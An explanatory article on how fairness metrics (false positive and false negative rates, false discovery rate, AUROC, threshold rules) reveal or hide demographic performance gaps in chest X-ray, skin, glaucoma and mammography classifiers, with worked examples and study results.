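# Measuring demographic performance gaps in medical imaging classifiers: which metrics reveal them and where they disagree

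## How a classifier's scores become decisions, and how groups are compared

A medical imaging classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a close-up of a mole, and estimates how likely the image is to show a particular finding. Developers train classifiers on large collections of past images. Hospitals can use them to sort a queue of scans, screen people for disease or support a radiologist's reading. A classifier that does well on average can still do worse for some patients than for others, so researchers compare its performance between groups of patients who share a recorded race, sex or age band. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) notes that reporting guidelines now ask for such comparisons. A gap is the difference between groups on some measure of performance.

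Several metrics measure performance gaps between demographic groups, and they can disagree about the same classifier, so one audit may find a wide gap where another finds none. Following a single image through the classifier helps show why.

### From a score to a call

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes classifiers that take a chest X-ray and return 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each observation that radiologists commonly record, such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart, or pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). If the patient has more than one view on file, the program keeps the highest score for each observation.

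Suppose a classifier gives a radiograph a score of 0.62 for pleural effusion. A triage system uses that score to decide whether to move the patient up the queue, so someone has to set a threshold. The same image counts as positive at a threshold of 0.5 but negative at 0.7.

The next example applies the threshold of 0.5 to 100 radiographs, 20 of which have an effusion on record. Its counts are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

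| | Effusion on record | No effusion on record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called positive | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Called negative | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of images with the finding, here 20%. Sensitivity is the share of those images that the classifier calls positive, 16 of 20, or 80%. The classifier misses the other 4, so the false negative rate is 20%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of images without the finding that the classifier calls positive, 8 of 80, or 10%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive calls that are correct, 16 of 24, or 67%. The false discovery rate is the share of positive calls that are wrong, 33%.

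The eight false alarms make up 10% of the patients without an effusion and 33% of the positive calls. Sensitivity and FPR are each calculated within one column of the table, so they do not depend on how many patients are ill. PPV does, because it is calculated across a row, which combines patients with and without an effusion. In a second group with only 10 effusions per 100 images, a classifier with the same sensitivity and FPR would make 8 correct positive calls and 9 wrong ones, and its PPV would fall from 67% to 47%.

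For most images in the large chest collections, the label "on record" in the table comes from a second program, which searches the radiologist's written report for mentions of each finding and marks it as present, absent or uncertain. Researchers must then decide how to treat the uncertain labels. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, counted them as negative, while Lotfinia and colleagues left such an image out for that finding. This choice can affect many labels. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air), the training data of Irvin and colleagues have almost twice as many uncertain studies as positive ones, 12.8% against 6.8%.

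### The threshold and the ROC curve

If the threshold in the example drops to 0.3, the classifier might catch 18 of the 20 effusions but also raise false alarms on 20 of the 80 other images. If the threshold rises to 0.7, the classifier might catch 12 effusions and raise 4 false alarms. Each threshold produces one pair of sensitivity and FPR values, called an operating point.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. The three thresholds above give points at 5% FPR and 60% sensitivity, 10% and 80%, and 25% and 90%. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that no image counts as positive, and rises to the top right, where every image does. A good classifier's curve bends towards the top left, above the diagonal that guessing would produce. The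 area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random image with the finding scores higher than a random image without it, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance.

A human reader who answers only yes or no produces a single point rather than a curve. Irvin and colleagues compared their model with three radiologists this way on 500 studies. For enlarged heart, lung edema and pleural effusion, the model's curve passed above all three radiologists' points. This gives some evidence about how well the model ranks studies, but it does not settle which point on the curve a hospital should use.

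Researchers choose the threshold in different ways. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used the one with the best F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, targeted an FPR of 20% across all patients, and Lotfinia and colleagues targeted a sensitivity of 80% on a separate set of images. All three studies then applied a single threshold to every group. But because their thresholds correspond to different points on the ROC curve, a five-point gap in one study is hard to compare with a five-point gap in another.

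An auditor can also draw a separate ROC curve for each group. The shared threshold corresponds to one point on each curve, and these points can differ in true positive rate, false positive rate, or both.

### The trap in the No finding label

One of the 14 labels, No finding, is positive when the report mentions no disease as present or possible, so a "positive" patient is a healthy one. A false positive for this label is an ill patient whom the classifier marks as healthy, which puts that patient at the back of a triage queue. With a disease label such as pneumonia, a false positive instead leads to a closer look at a patient who doesn't have the disease.

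Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues call the FPR for No finding the underdiagnosis rate, because a false positive on this label means that an ill patient was classified as healthy. The claim that chest classifiers underdiagnose under-served patients is based on this rate. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also compared groups on FPR for No finding, but used the false negative rate for every disease, because both errors leave an illness untreated.

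A reader who forgets the reversal can easily misread a table. Glocker and colleagues trained a classifier on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, and reported both labels by race:

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| No finding, FPR (ill, called healthy) | 19% | 25% |
| No finding, sensitivity (healthy, called healthy) | 75% | 80% |
| Pleural effusion, FPR (no effusion, false alarm) | 22% | 15% |
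| Pleural effusion, sensitivity (effusion, caught) | 84% | 79% |

Compared with White patients, the classifier leans towards calling Black patients healthy. This raises their FPR for No finding, where a false positive is a missed illness, and lowers it for pleural effusion, where a false positive is a false alarm. Reading both rows as "lower is better" obscures this shared pattern, because the classifier then appears worse for Black patients on one label and better for them on the other. The sensitivity rows also fit the pattern, as the classifier recognises a larger share of healthy Black patients and catches a smaller share of their effusions. At Stanford, the two FPRs differed in the same directions by smaller amounts, with 23% for Black patients and 20% for White patients under No finding, and 16% and 21% under effusion.

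This tendency may not be a fault of the model, because Black patients in the Boston test set had effusions recorded in 17% of images, compared with 27% for White patients.

The No finding label is also unreliable. In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist labelled 687 reports by hand and agreed with only 38% of the labelling program's No finding labels. This was close to the lowest agreement for any of the 14 labels. The figure is probably higher for ordinary reports, because the researchers chose the sample to cover the various diseases and it held only 30 true cases of No finding.

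### The collections, and what they record about patients

Four public image collections appear often in this literature: MIMIC-CXR (described by Johnson and colleagues), CheXpert (Irvin and colleagues), NIH ChestX-ray14 (Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues), and the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) counted the ISIC images with recorded age and sex.

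| Collection | Where the images come from | Images | Race on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, 2011–2016 | 377,110 | Yes, through linked hospital records |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | 224,316 | Yes, in a separate release |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda, 1992–2015 | 112,120 | No |
| ISIC archive | Skin lesions from many institutions | 81,155 with age and sex | No |

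The NIH hospital is unusual because it admits patients for having an illness that its institutes are studying. Its "No finding" label also covers a different list of diseases. Yang and colleagues found that label on 54% of NIH images, 40% of MIMIC-CXR images and 10% of CheXpert images, so it describes rather different sets of people in each dataset.

MIMIC-CXR does not include patients' race, so researchers look it up in MIMIC-IV, a database of clinical records from the same hospital, but not every patient has an entry there. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 60,547 patients this way and found sex and age for 95% but race for only 79%. They warn that the missing patients may differ systematically from the rest. They also used the race recorded at the earliest admission, whereas Lotfinia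 and colleagues used the one recorded most often across all admissions. A patient whose recorded race changed between visits can therefore belong to different groups in the two studies.

For CheXpert, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had only sex and age data in 2021. Race data came out separately, and *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) then published race together with ethnicity, insurance type and other details. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) gives the shares as 56% White, 11% Asian and 5% Black, with race unknown for the remaining 28%. Race is self-reported in both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. People may describe their race differently over a lifetime, so even complete race data would be imprecise.

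The collections record sex as male or female, but the entry comes from the patient in MIMIC-CXR and from a clinician in CheXpert. None of the three chest collections routinely records gender. Researchers also divide age into different bands. Lotfinia and colleagues put everyone under 40 together, while Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues separated patients under 20. That group had the highest underdiagnosis rate of any age band in MIMIC-CXR, a result that wider bands would have obscured.

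Dermatology datasets usually have no race data, so researchers use Fitzpatrick skin type instead, a six-step scale based on how skin burns and tans in the sun, from I (palest) to VI (darkest). It is an imperfect substitute because people of one race can span several steps. The volunteers in *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (2024) could report race and skin type separately, and skin type was the item they were least likely to fill in. The ISIC metadata lack skin type, according to *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* (2025), which also cites a review of 70 studies where only 7 gave any information on skin tone. An audit on ISIC images can therefore compare sexes and ages but not skin types. This matters because such collections tend to under-represent darker skin, as *A Patient-Centric Dataset of Images and Metadata for Identifying Melanomas* (2020)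 acknowledges of its own ISIC images.

Researchers can also compare intersectional groups, whose members share two or more attributes, such as Black women or Hispanic patients under 40. Groups shrink quickly as attributes are added, so studies set a minimum size. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, for example, omit groups of 15 or fewer.

### Turning several groups into one gap

The gap between two groups is the difference between their values. When there are more than two groups, the usual summary is the highest value minus the lowest. In the Boston results of Glocker and colleagues, the FPR for No finding was 25% for Black, 19% for White and 17% for Asian patients, so the race gap is 8 points, although Black and White patients differ by 6. The 8-point gap means 8 more false positives per 100 images without the label among Black patients than among Asian patients.

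A highest-minus-lowest gap can't be negative, and it doesn't show which groups had the highest and lowest values. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore list those two groups next to it. Yang and colleagues instead chose two large groups in advance for each attribute, such as White and Black patients, or patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 and over, and ignored the other groups.

A gap also doesn't show how well a classifier performs. If one classifier has an AUROC of 0.90 for men and 0.85 for women, and another has 0.80 for both, the second has no gap but performs worse for both groups. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), a benchmark covering ten medical imaging datasets, reports the worst-off group's performance as well as the gap, and argues that the worst-off group may be the better guide for diagnosis. That seems right when no patient's gain has to come at another's expense.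 *MEDFAIR* gives more weight to the gap when groups compete for a limited number of intensive care beds.

Auditors then have four kinds of metric to choose from, each suited to a different question:

- Error rates at a shared threshold. Among patients who are ill, or among those who are not, does the classifier make more mistakes in one group than in another?
- Ranking accuracy, measured by AUROC within each group. Leaving the threshold aside, does the classifier separate ill from healthy patients equally well in every group?
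- Calibration within groups. If the classifier gives a score of 0.3, do about three in ten such images show the finding, whichever group the patients belong to?
- Equalised-odds scores, which fold the gaps in sensitivity and FPR into a single number. How far is the classifier from having the same sensitivity and the same FPR in all groups?

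## False positive and false negative rates at a shared threshold

The most direct way to look for a gap is to apply one threshold to every patient and count the mistakes in each group. The best-known audit of this kind is the 2021 underdiagnosis study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues. Its results depend heavily on which mistakes one counts and what one divides them by.

### The 2021 underdiagnosis study

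The researchers trained a DenseNet-121, a widely used image-recognition network, separately on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, NIH ChestX-ray14, and all three combined. The combined set has 707,626 images and keeps only the eight labels the three datasets share. For each of the four training sets, they trained the network five times with different random seeds, tested each version on the same held-out images, and averaged the results. The network received only images, not the patients' race, sex or age. Its AUROC, averaged over labels, ranged from 0.805 on CheXpert to 0.859 on the combined set, at or near the best published results of the time.

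They then set a single threshold for the No finding label and compared the underdiagnosis rate across groups. In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for female patients, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher rates. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, and the highest rates were among under-20s who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The smallest intersectional groups did not consistently have the highest rates, so a lack of training images can't be the whole explanation.

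The pattern was similar in two of the other three settings:

| Images | Sex with the higher underdiagnosis rate | Age band with the highest underdiagnosis rate | Age band with the fewest healthy patients called ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Female | 0–20 | 0–20 |
| CheXpert | Female | 20–40 | 20–40 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | Male | Over 80 | 0–20 |
| All three combined | Female | 0–20 | 0–20 |

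In the NIH images, men and the over-80s had the highest underdiagnosis rates. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest small numbers as one reason, which is plausible for the over-80s. This group makes up 1% of the collection, so a test set of 6,373 images would include about 64 from it, and only those of ill patients count towards the rate. But small numbers can't explain the result for men, who account for 56% of the images. The hospital's unusual patients and its different list of diseases seem more likely reasons.

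Ill patients whom the classifier wrongly labeled healthy were more likely than ill patients in general to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion. A group's underdiagnosis rate therefore depends partly on which diseases its members have.

### What it means when the two errors move in opposite directions

A high underdiagnosis rate could mean the classifier is simply worse at reading a group's images. To test this, the researchers also compared the false negative rate for the "No finding" label, which is the share of healthy patients the classifier called ill.

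Suppose that in one group the classifier labels 20% of ill patients healthy (false negatives) and 25% of healthy patients ill (false positives). If a second group's images were harder to read, both rates should rise, perhaps to 28% and 33%. If the classifier instead labelled patients in the second group healthy more often, whether or not they were ill, the false negative rate would rise and the false positive rate would fall, perhaps to 28% and 18%. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this second pattern in every setting, except among the youngest and oldest NIH patients. They concluded that the classifiers selectively underdiagnosed under-served patients, and that random error alone could not explain the gap.

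This rules out random error as the main cause. It gives less evidence of what the cause is, because the two error rates also move in opposite directions whenever one group's scores are lower or higher than another's, for whatever reason. In Glocker and colleagues' Boston results, sensitivity minus FPR for "No finding" was 0.55 for both White and Black patients. They describe most such shifts as the model performing differently in the two groups, rather than better or worse, but add that a higher FPR for "No finding" would still leave more ill patients undiagnosed. Critics of the 2021 study have argued that patient mix and label errors could produce the same pattern.

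This trade-off also appears with disease labels. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers on MIMIC-CXR. In 60 of them, the race group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity, compared with about 29 expected by chance. Among patients under 40, the typical classifier had a false positive rate of 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients, and its sensitivity was 50% for Hispanic patients and 70% for White patients. Someone comparing only false positive rates would have concluded that the classifiers worked better for young Hispanic patients than for young White patients.

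A higher false positive rate in one group doesn't always come with a lower false negative rate. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* compared a pneumonia classifier's errors in men and women, using 250 images with pneumonia and 250 without for each sex. The classifier produced 73 false positives in women and 55 in men, but it did not detect more pneumonia cases in women (200, against 205 in men). The difference in sensitivity is well within chance, and the difference in FPR is borderline. Still, this looks more like lower accuracy on women's images than a tendency to classify women as ill.

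### The same study, with the opposite result

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also reported the false discovery rate for No finding, which is the share of patients the classifier calls healthy who are ill. This rate was lower for female patients than for male ones, and lower for younger patients than for older ones. Female and younger patients had the worse underdiagnosis rates with the same classifier, threshold and images.

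Both metrics count the same mistakes, but the underdiagnosis rate divides them by all the ill patients in the group, and the false discovery rate by everyone called healthy, a total that grows with the number of healthy patients. The following invented example has 1,000 patients in each group:

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 600 |
| Ill, called healthy | 60 | 90 |
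| Underdiagnosis rate | 30% | 15% |
| Healthy | 800 | 400 |
| Healthy, called healthy | 680 | 300 |
| All called healthy | 740 | 390 |
| False discovery rate | 8% | 23% |

The classifier is twice as likely to miss an ill younger patient as an ill older one. But few younger patients are ill, so their group has only 60 mistakes to 680 correct calls, compared with 90 mistakes to 300 correct calls in the older group.

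As a formula, among the patients called healthy:

wrong calls ÷ correct calls = (FPR ÷ sensitivity) × (ill patients ÷ healthy patients)

The first factor describes the classifier's behaviour in the group, and it is worse for the younger patients (0.35 against 0.20). The second describes the group itself, and it is six times as high for the older patients (1.5 against 0.25), so the difference in prevalence outweighs the first factor and reverses the result. If the older group had the same prevalence as the younger group and its error rates stayed the same, its false discovery rate would be 5%, and it would do better on both metrics.

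The reversal also appears by race in the Boston data. The No finding label applied to 29% of White patients' test images and 36% of Black patients'. These shares and the error rates that Glocker and colleagues published give a false discovery rate of about 39% for White patients and 36% for Black patients, although Black patients' underdiagnosis rate was 6 percentage points higher.

The false discovery rate and the underdiagnosis rate serve different purposes, and neither is a corrected version of the other. A doctor who has just read "No finding" on a report needs the false discovery rate, which is how often such reports are wrong. Someone who asks whether ill patients get the same chance of treatment needs the underdiagnosis rate. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues prefer the underdiagnosis rate because of the harm a missed illness does in triage. They argue that low prevalence in a group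 does not justify a higher underdiagnosis rate, since the group's ill members are still worse off if the classifier overlooks them more often.

### A model trained without disease labels

A classifier trained on labels from clinical reports could learn doctors' habits of underdiagnosis. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) audited CheXzero, a model trained without such labels. It learned from MIMIC-CXR images paired with radiologists' written reports. To check for pneumonia, it compares how well an image matches the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia".

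Training CheXzero without labels did not remove the gaps, though the reports it learned from could reflect many of the same habits as labels. On MIMIC-CXR, it had higher underdiagnosis rates for female, Black and younger patients. The FPR for No finding was about 20 points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80, while the difference in false negative rates again ran in the opposite direction. On test images from the same hospital, CheXzero's gaps were smaller than those of an ordinary classifier with similar AUROC, but they were generally larger on collections from other hospitals.

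The researchers also tested the model on 48 findings from PadChest, a Spanish collection. False negative rates differed between men and women by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of these findings, and between the youngest adults and the over-80s by more than 20 points for 45. The largest age gap was 100 points, for tracheostomy tubes, so the model missed every tube in one age band and none in the other. Only 163 images across all ages showed these tubes, so that figure may rest on very few patients.

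On 666 Stanford images, CheXzero had wider demographic gaps in false negative rate than three radiologists did for an enlarged area around the heart, pleural effusion and lung opacity. This comparison is hard to interpret because each radiologist has their own operating point, while CheXzero's depends on a threshold the researchers chose. A different threshold would have given different gaps.

### Glaucoma, where the race gap runs the other way

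Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2023, *Evaluate underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis bias of deep learning model*) trained a classifier to detect primary open-angle glaucoma, a common cause of blindness, in photographs of the back of the eye. They used 37,399 images from a long-running US trial of people with raised eye pressure. Because the label is a disease, underdiagnosis means a false negative.

The classifier missed more glaucoma in women than in men, more in people under 60 than in older people, and more in non-Black than in Black participants. The race gap was small overall, at 2.5 percentage points, but reached 8.6 points among women. False positives were more common in men and in older people, and similar for Black and non-Black participants.

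In each comparison the classifier missed more glaucoma in the group where glaucoma was rarer:

| | Glaucoma in the group with more missed cases | Glaucoma in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women, 4.8% | Men, 8.1% |
| Age | Under 60, 2.6% | 60 and over, 9.0% |
| Race | Non-Black, 5.5% | Black, 8.7% |

This may also explain why Black patients have worse results in chest X-ray audits but slightly better ones in the glaucoma trial. They had fewer recorded effusions than White patients in the Boston chest X-rays, but more disease than other participants in the glaucoma trial. The number of images doesn't fit as an explanation, because women had more images than men and still had more missed cases.

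### Mammograms without cancer

Some audits can measure only one of the two errors. In *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran an FDA-approved commercial algorithm on screening mammograms from 4,855 women at Duke University. They chose roughly equal numbers of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic women, none of whom was diagnosed with cancer in the following two years. Every mammogram the algorithm flagged was therefore a false positive, as RSNA's *Age, Race Impact AI Performance on Digital Mammograms* (2024) explains.

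At the vendor's own threshold, the odds of a false positive were 1.5 times as high for Black women as for White women, and 0.7 times as high for Asian women. They were 1.9 times as high at ages 71 to 80 as at 51 to 60, and 0.6 times as high at 41 to 50. The gap in percentage points that an odds ratio implies depends on the reference group's false positive rate. If that rate were 15% for White women, an odds ratio of 1.5 would put the rate for Black women at 21%, a gap of 6 points. If it were 5% for White women, the rate for Black women would be 7%, a gap of 2 points.

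A test set without cancers can't measure sensitivity, so the Duke figures fit two explanations. The algorithm might give Black women higher scores whether or not they have cancer, in which case it would also catch more of their cancers at the same threshold. Or it might be less accurate on their mammograms, giving them more false alarms without catching more of their cancers. Cancer-free mammograms are plentiful, though, so researchers using this design can draw a large sample from every group.

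*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* shows a gap in the same direction among women with a biopsy clip in the breast. The FPR calculated from its counts is 6.1% for White women and 9.8% for all others. Among women with earlier breast surgery, the rates are 6.5% and 8.6%. None of these rates are adjusted for age or breast density.

Results are less clear in studies that include both positive and negative cases. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that race and age no longer predicted false positives once the analysis accounted for other characteristics, and that false negatives were slightly more common in White patients. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity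 by race or age, but it included only 202 patients, too few to rule out gaps of the size seen at Duke.

### How the threshold rule changes the gap

All these gaps depend on the threshold. Researchers set it by several rules besides the best F1 score, an overall FPR of 20% and an overall sensitivity of 80%. In the CheXzero audit, Yang and colleagues maximised sensitivity minus FPR. In *meval*, a software toolbox for comparing groups, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) used the prevalence (or base rate) as the threshold for skin lesions. For chest X-rays they maximised the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity (the square root of their product). They attribute this rule to the 2021 underdiagnosis study, although that study's methods section gives the best F1 score. Some papers, including the glaucoma study, state no rule. A program that picks the more likely of two answers uses a threshold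 of 0.5.

A hypothetical example shows how much the rule matters. Two groups are the same size, and each has a prevalence of 25%. The classifier separates images with and without the finding equally well in both groups, but gives group B somewhat lower scores throughout.

| Rule | Threshold | FPR, group A / B | Sensitivity, group A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall FPR of 20% | 0.20 | 27% / 13% | 92% / 81% |
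| Prevalence, or best geometric mean | 0.25 | 23% / 11% | 89% / 77% |
| Overall sensitivity of 80% | 0.30 | 19% / 8% | 87% / 73% |
| Best F1 | 0.37 | 15% / 6% | 83% / 68% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.50 | 10% / 4% | 76% / 58% |

(The scores follow bell curves on a log-odds scale. In each group the curves for images with and without the finding lie two standard deviations apart, and group B's curves lie half a standard deviation below group A's.)

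As the threshold rises from the top row to the bottom, the FPR gap shrinks from 14 points to 6 and the sensitivity gap grows from 11 points to 18, even though the classifier is the same. A gap is widest when the threshold falls where most of the relevant scores lie, because a small difference in scores between groups then puts many more of one group's images above it. A low threshold falls among the scores of images without the finding, which widens the FPR gap, while a high threshold falls among the scores of images with the finding, which widens the sensitivity gap. A threshold of 0.5 will therefore make the disparity look smaller in an audit that reports only FPR and larger in one that reports only sensitivity.

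The rules diverge further when a finding is rare. At a prevalence of 2%, the prevalence rule labels an image positive if it scores at least 0.02, while few images may reach the 0.5 threshold.

A threshold chosen to give a target overall rate also depends mostly on the largest group. White patients supplied 77% of the images in Glocker and colleagues' Boston test set, so setting the overall FPR at 20% almost guaranteed that their FPR would be close to 20%. It was within 2 points of that target on both labels. Smaller groups can end up much further from the target.

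In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing the threshold rule on a real classifier. They kept its scores for rare chest findings but replaced the best-F1 threshold with one that maximised sensitivity in the worst-off group, subject to a minimum PPV of 5%. On MIMIC-CXR, the false negative rate of the worst-off group fell from 95% to 88% by race, from 91% to 80% by sex, and from 98% to 87% by age, while positive calls for rare findings rose from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 studies. On VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, the false negative rate of the worst-off sex fell from 51% to 16%, and positive calls rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 studies, though the test set contained only 56 positive labels for rare findings. Papers that report a gap need to state the threshold rule, because changing it can alter error rates this much without any retraining.

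Error rates also depend on which patients were used to set the threshold. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* set the thresholds of three commercial systems on women aged 40 to 49 and then applied them to screening patients of all ages. The FPR rose by 130%, 232% and 201%, while the cancer detection rate rose by only 19% to 36%. Thresholds set on women aged 70 to 74 lowered both rates. A hospital that adopts a vendor's threshold could see similar shifts if its patients differ from those the vendor used to set it.

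An audit can instead give each group its own threshold. Zong and colleagues report each group's sensitivity at the point where its own specificity is 80%. This fixes every group's FPR at 20%, so any gap has to appear in sensitivity. In the invented example, both groups would have a sensitivity of 88%, and the audit would find no gap. *FairREAD* (2024) sets each group's threshold where its sensitivity and specificity are closest to each other.

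Using separate thresholds in a hospital has drawbacks, several of which Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list. The hospital has to know each patient's group, and self-reported race is an imprecise guide. The number of thresholds multiplies with every attribute added, and small intersectional groups have too few images to set one accurately. Matching the groups on false positive rate alone is easy but can leave a large gap in the false negative rate. Matching them on both requires an operating point that lies on every group's ROC curve. Where the curves don't cross at a suitable place, the only way to match both rates is to make the classifier deliberately worse for some patients.

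## Equal ranking accuracy with unequal error rates

Changing a group's threshold only moves the group along its ROC curve. If two groups share a curve, a hospital can give them equal error rates by adjusting thresholds, without retraining the classifier. If one group's curve is below the other's, the classifier ranks that group's images less accurately, and changing the threshold cannot fix that. Comparing AUROC within each group is the usual way to distinguish the two cases.

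### How a shift in scores creates a gap

Suppose a classifier's raw scores, before it scales them to between 0 and 1, are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for images with the finding and for images without it. In group A, the scores average 2 for images with the finding and 0 for images without it. In group B, both averages are 0.5 higher. Group C differs from group A only in that images with the finding average 1.5, perhaps because the disease is at an earlier stage. The threshold is a raw score of 1 for all three groups.

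| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of scores without the finding | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Centre of scores with the finding | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| AUROC | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.856 |
| Sensitivity at threshold 1 | 84% | 93% | 69% |
| FPR at threshold 1 | 16% | 31% | 16% |

For curves like these, AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the two centres and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Adding 0.5 to every score in group B leaves the distance at 2, so AUROC stays at 0.921. But the shift puts more of group B's images above the threshold, both with and without the finding, so sensitivity rises by 9 percentage points and FPR by 15.

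Raising group B's threshold to 1.5 would give it the same error rates as group A. No threshold would do this for group C. Lowering its threshold to 0.5 raises its sensitivity to 84% but also raises its FPR to 31%. An auditor who compared only FPRs at the shared threshold would flag group B and miss group C, even though the classifier ranks group C's images less accurately.

Two groups can have equal AUROCs but different ROC curves. One group's curve can be higher than the other's at low false positive rates and lower at high ones, with the same area under both. An auditor who wants to know whether new thresholds would close a gap therefore needs to look at the curves as well as the areas.

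### Race gaps in 117 chest X-ray classifiers

Glocker and colleagues had found that a single chest X-ray model had similar ROC curves but different error rates across race groups. Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether this pattern is general, using 702,206 images from ten public datasets and 13 public image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers). They left each encoder unchanged and fitted a logistic regression to its output for each finding. This gave 133 classifiers: 117 for chest X-rays (13 findings for each of nine encoders), eight for skin cancer and eight for glaucoma.

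The main race results come from MIMIC-CXR (Boston) and CheXpert (Stanford), because they are the only chest X-ray collections in the study that record race. The researchers called a gap significant if it was larger than resampling the patients would produce by chance, after correcting for the number of classifiers tested.

| Race gaps within one hospital | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers with a significant AUROC gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
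| Median AUROC gap | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median AUROC gap expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Classifiers with a significant FPR gap | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median FPR gap | 12 points | 6 points |
| Median FPR gap expected by chance | 4 points | 3 points |
| Classifiers with a significant sensitivity gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |

In these classifiers, groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed findings, as a shift in scores would produce. In Boston, Hispanic patients had the lowest FPR in 89 of the 117 classifiers and the lowest sensitivity in 61. At Stanford, Black patients had the lowest FPR in 68 and the lowest sensitivity in 69. The overall link across race groups was weaker at Stanford, where the same group had both the lowest FPR and the lowest sensitivity in 48 classifiers, against 39 expected by chance. The link was clearest for sex. The sex with the lower FPR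 also had the lower sensitivity in 102 classifiers in Boston and 87 at Stanford, against about 59 expected by chance.

The choice of encoder made little difference. The researchers trained 22 more encoders on Boston X-rays, some on the hospital's natural mix of patients and some on a subset with 5,576 images from each of five race categories. With an untrained encoder that had random weights, this gave 299 more classifiers. None had a significant race gap in AUROC at either hospital, but 259 had one in FPR in Boston and 140 did at Stanford. The median FPR gap, averaged over the two hospitals, was 9.6 points with race-balanced encoders, 8.9 with encoders trained on the natural mix, and 9.3 with the untrained one.

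This makes the encoder's training data an unlikely source of the FPR gap. Training data could still contribute, because the logistic regression on top of every encoder learned from the same unbalanced images and the same labels. Balancing the data at that stage as well might give a different result.

### How much the missing AUROC gaps prove

A gap that isn't significant may still be real, so Lotfinia and colleagues report a critical value for each test, roughly the smallest observed gap that would count as significant before correction for multiple tests. For race gaps in AUROC, the median critical value was 0.082 in Boston and 0.065 at Stanford. Those are large gaps. In the bell-curve example, group C's AUROC is about 0.07 below group A's, and its sensitivity is 15 points lower at the same FPR. An AUROC deficit of that size could easily have gone undetected in Boston.

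A check with artificial gaps supports the same conclusion. The researchers shuffled race labels among patients to remove any real gap, then added random noise to one group's scores. The test detected the resulting gap 64% of the time when the median AUROC gap was 0.078, but only 25% of the time when it was 0.042.

The sensitivity results also suggest that the contrast between 107 significant FPR gaps and no significant AUROC gaps overstates how much the two metrics differ, although the FPR gaps themselves are well established. A shift in scores should change a group's sensitivity as well as its FPR, yet the test found no significant race gap in sensitivity in either hospital. This is probably because most X-rays don't show any given finding, so FPR is estimated from many more images than sensitivity. AUROC also depends on the images with the finding, so the test could have missed AUROC gaps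 for the same reason.

The researchers also applied a rougher test to nine published studies covering six types of imaging. Of 34 AUROC gaps between patient groups, at most one was significant, compared with 36 of 49 gaps in sensitivity or FPR. But some of the nonsignificant AUROC gaps were large. One skin-cancer classifier's AUROC was 0.15 lower for one skin-tone group than for the other, and the smaller group had 207 test images.

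### Two hospitals in one test set

When Lotfinia and colleagues combined the patients from all hospitals, 40 of the 117 chest classifiers showed a significant race gap in AUROC. The gap in false positive rate (FPR) became significant in all 117, with a median of 21 percentage points. One classifier for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) had an FPR of 34% for Asian patients and 11% for Hispanic patients.

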